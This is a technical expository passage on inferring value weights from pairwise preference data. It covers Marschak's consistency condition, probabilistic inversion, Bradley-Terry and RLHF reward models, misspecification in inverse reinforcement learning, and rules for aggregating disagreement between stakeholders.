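Many different populations fit the original survey about plans A, B and C, but slightly different percentages would have fitted none. Judgments can fail to fit any weights in three ways. A respondent may contradict herself, so that no weights explain her answers. A survey may produce percentages that no population of consistent people could give, whatever they value. Or consistent people could give the answers, but not if they value each plan by a weighted sum of its scores. An analyst has to find out which has happened before deciding whether to remove careless respondents or change the model of value.

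### People who contradict themselves

Neslo considers it unrealistic to expect no circular answers in a long list of comparisons. Like the users of UNIBALANCE, Neslo would remove only respondents who might have been guessing. Using circular answers to detect guessing requires more than three options, because someone who guesses when comparing three options avoids a circle 75% of the time.

The number of circular triples in a person's answers is a poor measure of how inconsistent the person is. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who compares options numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number every time, with one exception. Her answers contain one circular triple if the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, but 100 if she prefers 0 to 101, even though reversing a single answer would make her consistent in either case.

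Contradictory individuals can also go unnoticed in a survey's totals. If everyone guesses, every comparison splits 50/50, as it would in many consistent populations.

### Marschak's condition

The economist Jacob Marschak worked out which percentages a consistent population can produce, in *Binary Choice Constraints on Random Utility Indicators*. For three options, let p12 be the share of people who prefer option 1 to option 2, and define p23 and p31 in the same way. If everyone has a strict ranking, the condition is

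1 ≤ p12 + p23 + p31 ≤ 2

A person who agrees with all three of the statements "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1" has answered in a circle, and so has a person who rejects all three. Everyone with a consistent ranking therefore agrees with one or two of them. The shares of people who agree with each statement add up to the average number of statements that a person agrees with, so if everyone's ranking is consistent, the sum must lie between 1 and 2.

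The condition is also sufficient. We can spread the population evenly around a circle of circumference 1 and lay three arcs of lengths p12, p23 and p31 end to end around it. Each person agrees with the statements whose arcs cover her. The arcs have a total length between 1 and 2, so they cover each person once or twice. She therefore agrees with one or two statements, which always gives a consistent ranking. The share of people who agree with each statement is the length of its arc.

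Now suppose that 70% prefer option 1 to option 2, 70% prefer 2 to 3 and 70% prefer 3 to 1. A person with consistent preferences can agree with at most two of these statements, so no consistent population can produce these shares, which sum to 2.1. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 10% of them must have agreed with all three statements.

Majority choices that form a cycle can still be rational. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. The sum is exactly 2, and her choices form a cycle because she ranks the places differently on each of her three teaching days. A second academic chooses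 the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His choices look more orderly, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. If he always went to the closer place, he would have to choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

With up to five options, it is enough for every set of three to meet the condition. With six or more, every set of three must still meet it, but that is no longer enough. The condition assumes that people cannot declare a tie. Neslo proves that if they can, and a tie counts as a vote for both options, the upper limit rises from 2 to 3.

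Real surveys seldom break the condition by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, many from experiments designed to provoke circular preferences. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. This is good evidence that populations of consistent people could have produced such percentages. It is weaker evidence that the individuals were consistent, because a population of people choosing at random would also pass.

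The Bradley-Terry model fits the 70% cycle badly. If the same number of people answer each question, each option wins equally often, so the model predicts 50% for every comparison. Probabilistic inversion with PARFUM, applied to the values of the options, gets much closer. It divides the population equally among the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, which gives 66.7% for each comparison, the highest figure that all three comparisons can reach together.

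Data can also satisfy Marschak's condition but break the Bradley-Terry rule for odds. In Neslo's example, 75% prefer option 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3 and 75% prefer 1 to 3, but the rule requires 90% for the last comparison.

### When the weighted sum is at fault

Suppose the survey about the three plans had found that 50% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer B to C. Marschak's condition holds, because 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5. In one population that fits these results, 10% rank the plans ABC, 50% rank them BAC and 40% rank them CAB.

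But no distribution of weights on safety fits these judgments. Preferring A to C requires w above 0.6 and preferring B to C requires w below 0.4. No weight satisfies both, so the two shares should add up to at most 100%. Here they add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have put C last.

IPF never settles on this survey. It gradually empties the two middle response cells and then moves people back and forth between the outer ones, so its result depends on which question it fitted last:

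| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| IPF, just after fitting A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| IPF, just after fitting A over C | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| IPF, just after fitting B over C | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| PARFUM | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bradley-Terry, any β | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry, β and weights not negative | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Gietl and Reffel (2012), in *Accumulation Points of the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure*, prove that when IPF fits a table's row and column totals in turn and fails to converge, it ends up alternating between exactly two limits. The survey's questions about C alone form such a table, in which the entry for people who prefer both A and B to C is impossible. Other researchers had conjectured this behaviour in 1994, apparently unaware that Csiszár and Tusnády had published the essential proof in 1984.

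Du and colleagues warn that in large problems an analyst has no clear point at which to stop IPF. The result may rest on very few samples and reproduce some judgments well and others very badly. They prefer PARFUM when judgments conflict, as happened in the study of animal-borne diseases. In the altered survey, the opposing adjustments to the outer cells cancel, so PARFUM converges with half the population below 0.4 and half above 0.6, and misses two of the three rates by 0.1.

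The Bradley-Terry model with one shared weight fits perfectly, which is more misleading than a bad fit. As before, w is 0.5, but the answers about C now require −0.1β = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so β ≈ −4.1. A negative β means that people tend to choose the plan they value less. The model therefore predicts that about 98% of people would choose a dangerous, expensive plan scoring (0, 0) over a safe, cheap one scoring (1, 1). This is not credible, so the negative sign shows that the model is wrong. If the analyst rules out negative values, the best fit is β = 0, which gives the same three predictions as PARFUM but describes people choosing at random instead of two firm camps.

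In both comparisons, too many people in PARFUM's population prefer C, so respondents may see a drawback in C that its scores leave out. If C scores (0.4, 0.4) instead, people prefer A to C when w is above 0.4, and B to C when w is below 0.6. A uniform distribution of w then reproduces all three percentages exactly. A missing criterion on which C does badly could also explain the percentages. The analyst can't tell from this survey which explanation is right, but can test each by asking about other compromise plans.

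### Values and irrationality

The negative β is an example of a problem mentioned earlier, that people who choose badly can look like people with the opposite values who choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem affects any attempt to infer values from behaviour without assumptions about how people choose.

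"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, and the analyst must find a pair with p(R) = π. But every reward function belongs to such a pair, because it can be combined with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the analyst knows all of π.

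Nor does it help to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and identify three pairs that are nearly as simple as possible:

- She values nothing, and her planner always produces π.
- She values doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She values not doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

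Anyone who has a program for π can write each of these with a few extra lines. A believable account of a person needs much more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate and why it affects what she will pay for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the believable pair longer. They prove that reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

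This result depends on the programming language, because some contrived language could express the true pair in one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

Their own answer is to add "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Requiring non-negative weights on safety and low cost is one such assumption, and it excludes the reversed pair for plans A, B and C. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to learning values from behaviour alone than to estimating the weights of criteria that everyone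 agrees are good.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that he probably will. Her action is the same either way, but an observer who could see which information she used might be able to tell which she wants. The observer would still have to know what the steps in her reasoning mean, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

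### How much a slightly wrong model matters

An analyst who accepts some model of human choice will still get the details wrong. Suppose again that plan A takes five years to build, and that a person has w = 0.7, β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.95 a year. She chooses A over C 43% of the time. An analyst who knows β but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer w ≈ 0.92, and the model will fit her choices between A and C perfectly.

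Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask when such errors stay small. Let f be the model the analyst assumes and g the way people really choose. Let R1 be the reward the analyst infers and R2 the true reward. The central requirement of their definition is that R1 and R2 are at most ε apart whenever f(R1) = g(R2). The distance between two rewards is zero when they rank all policies the same way, and can reach 1 when their rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

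Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny difference between the true and the assumed behaviour can produce an enormous error. But their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, which no natural bias would do. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

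average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

Assuming that a single reward fits best, and that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards in the parameters at a rate of at least c, improving the model of behaviour steadily tightens the limit on the error. Small errors in the model also did little harm in tests on grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including a test with a bias derived from real people's play.

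Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often the curvature condition holds. The condition is doubtful when criteria rise and fall together, because shifting weight from one to another then hardly changes the fit, and c is close to zero.

The two papers also measure error differently. Suppose someone chooses a safe plan over an otherwise equal unsafe one 51% of the time, so her fitted coefficient for safety is 0.04. If a slight habit of picking the second plan on the page lowers the rate to 49%, the coefficient becomes −0.04. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible one. Hong and colleagues' measure is right for predicting her next choice, but Skalse and Abate's is right for a machine that will pursue the learned reward as far as it can,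 because the change of sign would make the machine seek out unsafe plans.

How much a bias matters also depends on whether the analyst knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that in simulations, wrongly assuming that people choose noisily but otherwise rationally did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes she saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the larger one.

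Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties.

### What each method shows when it fails

When probabilistic inversion can't reproduce the judgments, IPF keeps cycling and PARFUM leaves a gap between the fitted and observed percentages. Du and colleagues measure this gap by adding up the relative information needed to correct each answer separately. The total is zero for the original survey, about 0.008 for the 70% cycle and about 0.040 for the altered survey. To find the cause, the analyst can fit the values of the options directly, without weights. If that works but the weighted sum doesn't, as with the altered survey, the problem is in the scores or the sum. If neither works, the problem is in the answers, or there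 are too few samples.

Preference learning returns a best fit for any data, so the analyst has to check the fitted model's predictions against the answers. With 100 answers to each question, the Bradley-Terry fit to the 70% cycle misses the observed proportion by four standard errors on every comparison. The altered survey would pass this check, and only the sign of β reveals the problem.

Inverse reinforcement learning also returns a reward for almost any behaviour, and may match the observed totals exactly even when a single reward is used to describe a mixed population. Its errors tend to appear only when the analyst tests the reward on a different kind of choice. For example, the analyst who misjudged the discount factor would expect the person to choose B over C 7% of the time if both plans took effect immediately, but the person would actually do so 18% of the time.

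## What happens to disagreement between stakeholders

A town choosing between plans A, B and C can build only one, even if its residents disagree. The result of probabilistic inversion preserves their disagreement, so someone still has to choose a plan. Fitting a single reward model resolves the disagreement by a rule the developers may not know they are using.

### Spread that evidence does not remove

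Probabilistic inversion fits a population to the survey, and disagreement appears in that population as the spread of w, the weight on safety. With three or more criteria, it also appears as correlation between weights. Suppose half of the residents put a weight of 0.4 on safety and half put 0.1, the same is true of wildlife, and the remaining weight goes to cost. A restored marsh scores 1 on safety and wildlife and 0 on cost, while a cheap plan scores 0.9 on cost and 0 on safety and wildlife.

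If the residents who care about safety also care about wildlife, half of the town values the marsh at 0.8 and the cheap plan at 0.18, the other half values them at 0.2 and 0.72, and the vote is a tie. If the residents who care about safety are the ones who don't care about wildlife, everybody values the marsh at 0.5 and the cheap plan at 0.45, and the marsh wins unanimously. The average weights are the same in both cases, so only the correlation between the safety and wildlife weights shows whether the marsh would divide people.

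Neslo and Cooke keep the whole distribution because observation makes people's beliefs converge but not their utilities. Residents may well change their weights after a public debate, but the theory of rational preference doesn't determine which way the weights should move.

Cooke treats experts on factual questions very differently, testing them on questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*). As in the plume study, each expert gives three percentiles for every quantity, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If 20 true values fall into her intervals in the proportions she stated (1, 9, 9 and 1), her calibration score is 1. If five fall into each interval, her ranges were far too narrow and the score is about 0.0001. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure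 of how informative her ranges are, and gives experts below a cutoff no weight.

Cooke and Goossens distinguish three aims that such a study can have:

- A census describes the range of views in a community. On a panel of five, an outlier who speaks for 1% of the field might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5.
- Political consensus gives each interest group its share of influence, usually an equal one. This was the reasoning behind the equally weighted panels in the nuclear accident study that produced the plume data.
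- Rational consensus requires the parties to commit to a method before they know its result. The method must be open to review, test the experts against data, encourage honest answers and prejudge nobody.

If an analyst can't find relevant test questions, Cooke and Goossens think rational consensus can't be achieved and recommend one of the other aims. Value weights have no such questions, because there is no true weight on safety to score a resident against.

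The choice between the other two aims can change the result. Suppose 10% of the town lives on the seafront, where 90% prefer A to C, compared with 40% elsewhere. A census would find that 45% of the whole town prefer A, the same figure as in the survey. Giving the seafront and the rest of the town equal influence raises that figure to 65%.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model does with answers from people who disagree. Let p(a, c) be the share of answers that favour option a over option c, and let r(a) be the fitted reward of a. If every pair comes up equally often, setting the gradient of the Bradley-Terry likelihood to zero gives, for every option a,

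Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where both sums run over the other options. The right-hand side divided by the number of other options is the average share of comparisons that a wins, known as its Borda count after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides turns the left-hand side into S(r(a)), where

S(x) = Σ_c σ(x − r(c))

now runs over all the options, including a. S is the same function for every option, and it rises with x. An option therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

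In the survey about the three plans, A and B each have a Borda count of 47.5% and C has 55%, so a reward model would put C first. C also has the highest average value in the population that probabilistic inversion finds from a uniform start, at 0.6 against 0.5 for the other two. But some populations that fit the same survey have an average w of 0.68, which makes A the best plan on average. The reward model would still put C first, because the survey answers are the same.

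When people make no errors, an option's Borda count is the share of the other options that each person ranks below it, averaged over people. It therefore depends on how many options each person ranks lower, not on how strongly they prefer this one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their feedback would lead the chatbot to mention the grant less, greatly harming the few who need it. Conversely, they warn that a system that follows the strongest preferences could cater to extremists.

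Borda counts and average values agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. A weighted sum generally breaks this condition. For example, everyone values C at 0.6, while the value of A varies from person to person and the value of B varies in exactly the opposite way.

Respondents can also gain by lying. Suppose 50% of the town ranks the plans ACB, 40% ranks them BCA, and 5% gives each of the rankings CAB and CBA. The Borda counts are 52.5% for A, 42.5% for B and 55% for C. If one in five of the ACB group pretends to prefer B to C, C falls to 50% and B rises to 47.5%, so A wins instead of C. An analyst who had the complete rankings and scored the plans with a weighted sum would notice the lie, because no weight on safety puts C last.

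### Compromises and the choice of comparisons

Shirali and colleagues use summaries of different lengths to show how Borda counts and averages can differ. The readers form three groups of equal size, and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
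| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups mildly prefer it to either alternative. Its fitted reward would be only about 0.01 higher than the others, so a language model that stays close to its starting point would hardly change. But if the readers never erred, the medium summary would beat each of the others by two to one.

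Borda counts also depend on which options people compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equal groups judge three responses:

| Reward | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When people compare the first two responses directly, 50.2% choose the second. Against the third response, the first wins 57% of the time and the second 52%. The reward model ranks the second response highest if the third makes up 2% of the responses shown, but ranks the first highest if the third makes up 4%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more answers in the same proportions would not undo the reversal.

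Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in Pew Research Center data. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated how the answers would fare in pairwise comparisons. When all four are shown equally often, the third answer has the highest Borda count, although it is each group's second or third preference. "Not at all likely" has the highest average reward. Shifting a fifth of the probability of being shown from some answers to others changes the Borda winner.

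They picked this question as an illustration, and nobody in the survey compared the answers in pairs. The calculation also treats each political group as one noisy judge, so it counts disagreement within a party as error. Their wider check of 1,519 Pew questions is more informative. Changing which answers people compare could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top answer in 136. The problem is therefore common, but most of the rankings would stay the same whichever answers people compared.

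### Why anonymous answers can't reveal the average

A better fitting procedure would not solve this, because the data don't determine the average. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users prefer one response to another by 0.5 units of reward, while the other 10% find it offensive and rate it 10.5 units below the alternative. The offensive response is worse by 0.6 on average, but it wins 56% of comparisons. It would also win 56% if all users were identical and preferred it by 0.24. With one anonymous answer per person, no method can tell these two populations apart, even though the first prefers the alternative on average and the second prefers the offensive response.

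Shirali and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. They start with any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a number γ above 1, and add enough completely indifferent people to make the original population 1/γ of the total. The average reward of every option stays the same, since γ × 1/γ = 1. But as γ grows, a larger share of the answers comes from people who choose at random. If everyone originally preferred one option by 1 unit, the share who choose it falls from 73% to 50.5% at γ = 100 and to 50.05% at γ = 1,000.

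The same construction works for a population with the opposite ranking, so for any fixed sample size, both populations can produce data that is indistinguishable from coin tosses. An algorithm whose maximum number of answers depends only on the average rewards can therefore do no better than chance in the worst case.

The proof works only if a few people have extremely strong preferences. Nobody can have such preferences if scores run from 0 to 1 and each person's weights are non-negative and sum to one, because the values a person assigns to any two plans then differ by at most 1.

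### How much a bounded population can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the bounded case, in which every utility lies between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same noise parameter β. It defines a method's distortion as the highest average utility of any option divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, given unlimited data and the population that makes this ratio largest.

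Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5, and 19.9% of people value a special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50/50, because the minority's near-certain votes offset the majority's slight leaning. The special option is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but we can't tell from the answers which option is special.

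Making the majority's preference ever weaker, and the minority smaller to match, gives the general limit. If each person answers one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this limit. It chooses a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. For a single reward model, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the same expression:

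| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Proven upper limit for a single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The upper limit applies only if nothing restricts how far training can move the language model. Developers usually keep it close to a reference model, and then the reward model's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. In the proof, most comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model therefore ranks the two remaining responses mainly by how each does against the popular one, and it can give the higher score to the one that is far worse on average. If developers choose the pairs to compare in a correlated way, the distortion has no limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in every case. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the distortion is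 in today's chatbots.

### Repairs and the data they need

One repair needs no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a mean μ and a spread s for each response, and set the chance that a beats b to

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated impressions. The model also yields r², the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves account for. On a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together, so the model detected the mixture without being told of it.

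They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of labels scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the prompts. A second version of the distributional model did so on 13% when it scored each response by a pessimistic estimate that the response should exceed 99% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The labels were mixed because they were collected under two sets of instructions, not because people held different values. Forced choices also can't distinguish lasting disagreement from indifference, so a developer can use a large spread only to identify cases to investigate.

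Other repairs use information about who gave each answer. If developers know each annotator's type, they can train one reward model per type and average the results, at the cost of training and storing several models. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to learn the average directly, by showing every pair to one person of each type and keeping only the unanimous answers. Let Δ_u be the amount by which type u prefers the first response. The odds that everyone chooses it, as opposed to everyone rejecting it, are

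Π_u σ(Δ_u) / Π_u σ(−Δ_u) = e^(Σ_u Δ_u)

and the exponent is the average preference times the number of types. For medium against long summaries, the sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so unanimous trios favour the long summary by 2.7 to 1, as the averages require. But only 9% of trios are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the best policy must throw away every split vote.

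The unanimous-label method was tested on an eight-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types of people who preferred different response lengths. The trained reward model matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary training.

A cheaper repair needs only two labels from the same unidentified person. Such pairs show how much people's preferences vary, for the same reason that repeated questions do. Developers can then correct the predicted share for that variance:

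share ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) × variance of Δ

Here Δ̄ is the average preference and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. In the choice between medium and long, the average alone predicts that 41.7% choose medium. The correction raises this to 48.9%, close to the true 50.3%, so a model fitted with the correction no longer needs a higher reward for medium to explain the answers.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) replaces extra data with the assumption that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. If two options have equal averages, symmetry means that people split 50/50 between them, and raising one option's average can only raise its share. The majority in each comparison therefore favours the option with the higher average. The method fits a reward that agrees with as many individual answers as possible and ignores the size of each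 majority.

Ordinary training fits those sizes, which distorts the average. Aouad and colleagues show that when score differences are normally distributed, ordinary training recovers a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Each person counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing the first option. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone equally likely to choose either option and about 0.01 for someone 99% likely to choose one of them.

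*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 people simulated by a language model from long interviews with real people. With 200,000 answers, the ordinary reward model disagreed with the true average on about 13% of pairs and the sign estimator on less than 8%, even though the simulated population was not built to be symmetric. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds tests on real human feedback and reports better predictions than ordinary training and several methods that model groups. Symmetry still matters, because in the summaries example the groups are lopsided, the majority favours medium, and the sign estimator would choose it too.

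### Groups with their own weights

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when an analyst pools demonstrations, because fitting a single reward function means assuming that all the demonstrators have the same weights. One remedy is to sort people into groups and fit a separate weight vector to each group.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, grouped 388 Swiss train travellers by their value weights, using nine choices each traveller had made between two routes. The algorithm assigns every traveller to the group whose weights best match her choices, refits each group's weights, and repeats. It sometimes adds, removes or perturbs groups at random so that it doesn't settle on a poor grouping. All groups share the same scores for speed, cheapness and comfort.

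A single weight vector matched 80.7% of choices and put practically all the weight on comfort. Three groups matched 84.5%:

| Average group size | Speed | Cheapness | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Fitting all travellers together had hidden the tenth who chose almost entirely on price. The four-point improvement is weak evidence for three groups, since adding groups tends to raise the match when each traveller joins the one that suits her best. Two groups did best on the index the researchers used to choose the number. Better evidence is that business trips were more than twice as common in the group that valued speed as among travellers overall, although the algorithm was not given the purpose of any trip.

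In 2026 Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of decisions and trained a policy for each group. The data were again comparisons, this time between trajectories and made by simulated agents. They argue that rewards learned from behaviour alone may give the best course of action the highest score but score the others wrongly. In a simulated fire with five true weight vectors, the algorithm found four or five groups and matched 97% of the comparisons held out from training. In a driving task with 14, it found four to six and matched 91%. It evidently merges agents with similar weights, which is convenient for a summary but means that the number of groups is not a count of the value systems in a society.

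### From a distribution to one decision

When each group can have its own train route or chatbot, nobody has to reconcile the groups. But a town's sea wall is the same for everyone, so the town needs a rule for turning the distribution of weights into one choice.

The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest average value. Aouad and colleagues defend it with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society all judge gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Cooke and Goossens would dispute the premise that society judges gambles this way, since they hold that a group of rational individuals is not a rational individual.

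Shirali and colleagues offer a different argument. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of her choices, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. Averages meet this requirement, but the rule of helping the worst-off doesn't. That rule selects the medium summary, whose lowest reward is 1, but subtracting 5 from every reward of the readers who want detail makes it select the long one. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet the requirement.

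Averaging requires deciding how much each person should count, and neither argument establishes that. Reward-model researchers usually assume that everyone's judgments are equally noisy, so they measure how strongly people prefer something by how consistently they choose it. A reader who picks a long summary over a short one 98% of the time therefore counts as gaining 4 units more from the long one. If she is only more consistent because she is more careful than other readers, the average gives her too much influence.

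Normalised weights impose a different unit, in which a plan that scores 1 on everything is worth 1 to every resident and a plan that scores 0 on everything is worth 0. This assumes that the step from the worst plan to the best matters as much to someone on a hill as to someone whose house floods. In the population that probabilistic inversion found, C has the highest average, but A overtakes it if the people who lean towards safety have 2.2 times as much at stake as the others. As the case of Ann and Ben showed, we cannot tell whether they do from their choices, however many we observe.

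Rules that use only rankings avoid this assumption, but they don't all agree:

| Rule | Choice in the fitted population | Compares strength or level of value between people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | C (0.6, against 0.5 for A and B) | Yes |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | C (0.6, against 0 for A and B) | Yes |
| Wins a majority against each rival | C (55% against both) | No |
| Highest Borda count | C (55%, against 47.5%) | No |
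| Most first choices | A or B (45% each, against 10% for C) | No |

C is a fairly safe choice because four different rules select it. Where the rules disagree more widely, choosing between them is a judgment about values. Shirali and colleagues call it a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight. The town can't test its residents' weights against data, but it can agree on the rule before anyone knows which plan it selects, which is one of the conditions in Cooke's idea of rational consensus.

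## How well fitted weights predict new judgments

Before a town acts on fitted weights, its residents can reasonably ask whether the weights predict anything beyond the answers that produced them. Neslo complains that research on utility almost never tests this, and sets out five levels of validation:

1. The answers are logically consistent.
2. Some distribution of values for the options, with or without criteria behind them, reproduces the group's answers.
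3. The fitted weights reproduce the answers used to fit them.
4. Weights fitted to some of the answers predict the rest.
5. The weights predict how new people judge new options.

A flexible model can pass level 3 just by describing the data, but levels 4 and 5 require predictions. Four studies have tested probabilistic inversion at some or all of these levels. Kurowicka and colleagues did the study on animal-borne diseases, and the other three are in Neslo's dissertation.

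| Subject | Judges | Options | Criteria | Each judge's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-borne diseases | 11 experts | 30 invented diseases | 9 | Rank six overlapping groups of seven |
| Threats to marine ecosystems | 64 experts | 30 threats | 5 | Rank the five greatest and the five smallest |
| Health states | 19 people, 17 of them outside health care | 17 of 729 possible states | 6 | Rank five overlapping groups of five |
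| Nanotechnology in food | 21 experts | 26 invented products | 10 | Rank the five safest and the five riskiest |

### Consistency and fit

In the marine study, for 23 of the 30 threats, another threat scored at least as high on every criterion. No weighted sum with positive weights can rank any of these 23 first, yet the experts gave them 22% of their first places. Experts choosing at random would have picked one of them about 77% of the time, so Neslo calls the answers broadly consistent with the model. The experts who picked one may have had in mind a kind of harm that the five criteria leave out, rather than being careless.

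In the health study, Neslo kept only the 13 of 19 people who ranked all four repeated pairs of states the same way both times. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing this. For these 13 people, a distribution of values assigned freely to the 17 states explained 99.9% of the variation in the percentages (R² = 0.999), and a distribution of weights on the six criteria explained 96.4%. With all 19 people, the weights explained 90.6%.

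The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because each of the 13 people had given a consistent order, so together they form a population that reproduces the percentages exactly. The same argument applies to the food study, in which every expert's list of safest and riskiest products fits some set of values. Yet Neslo could not reproduce all the rankings in that study, even with freely assigned values, and succeeded only after leaving out placings that just one or two experts had given. Since a solution had to exist, the failure probably came from a shortage of suitable samples rather than from irrational experts.

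Kurowicka and colleagues also tested whether the experts agreed with one another. For each group of seven diseases, they added up each disease's ranks across the 11 experts and measured the spread of the seven totals. This measure is 0 if the totals are all equal and 3,388 if all the experts give the same order. It fell from 1,866 for the first group, whose diseases were generally more severe, to 680 for the fifth and 340 for the sixth. The researchers dropped the sixth group because it fell below 630, a level that random rankings would reach only about 5% of the time. They concluded that experts find it harder to tell mild diseases apart.

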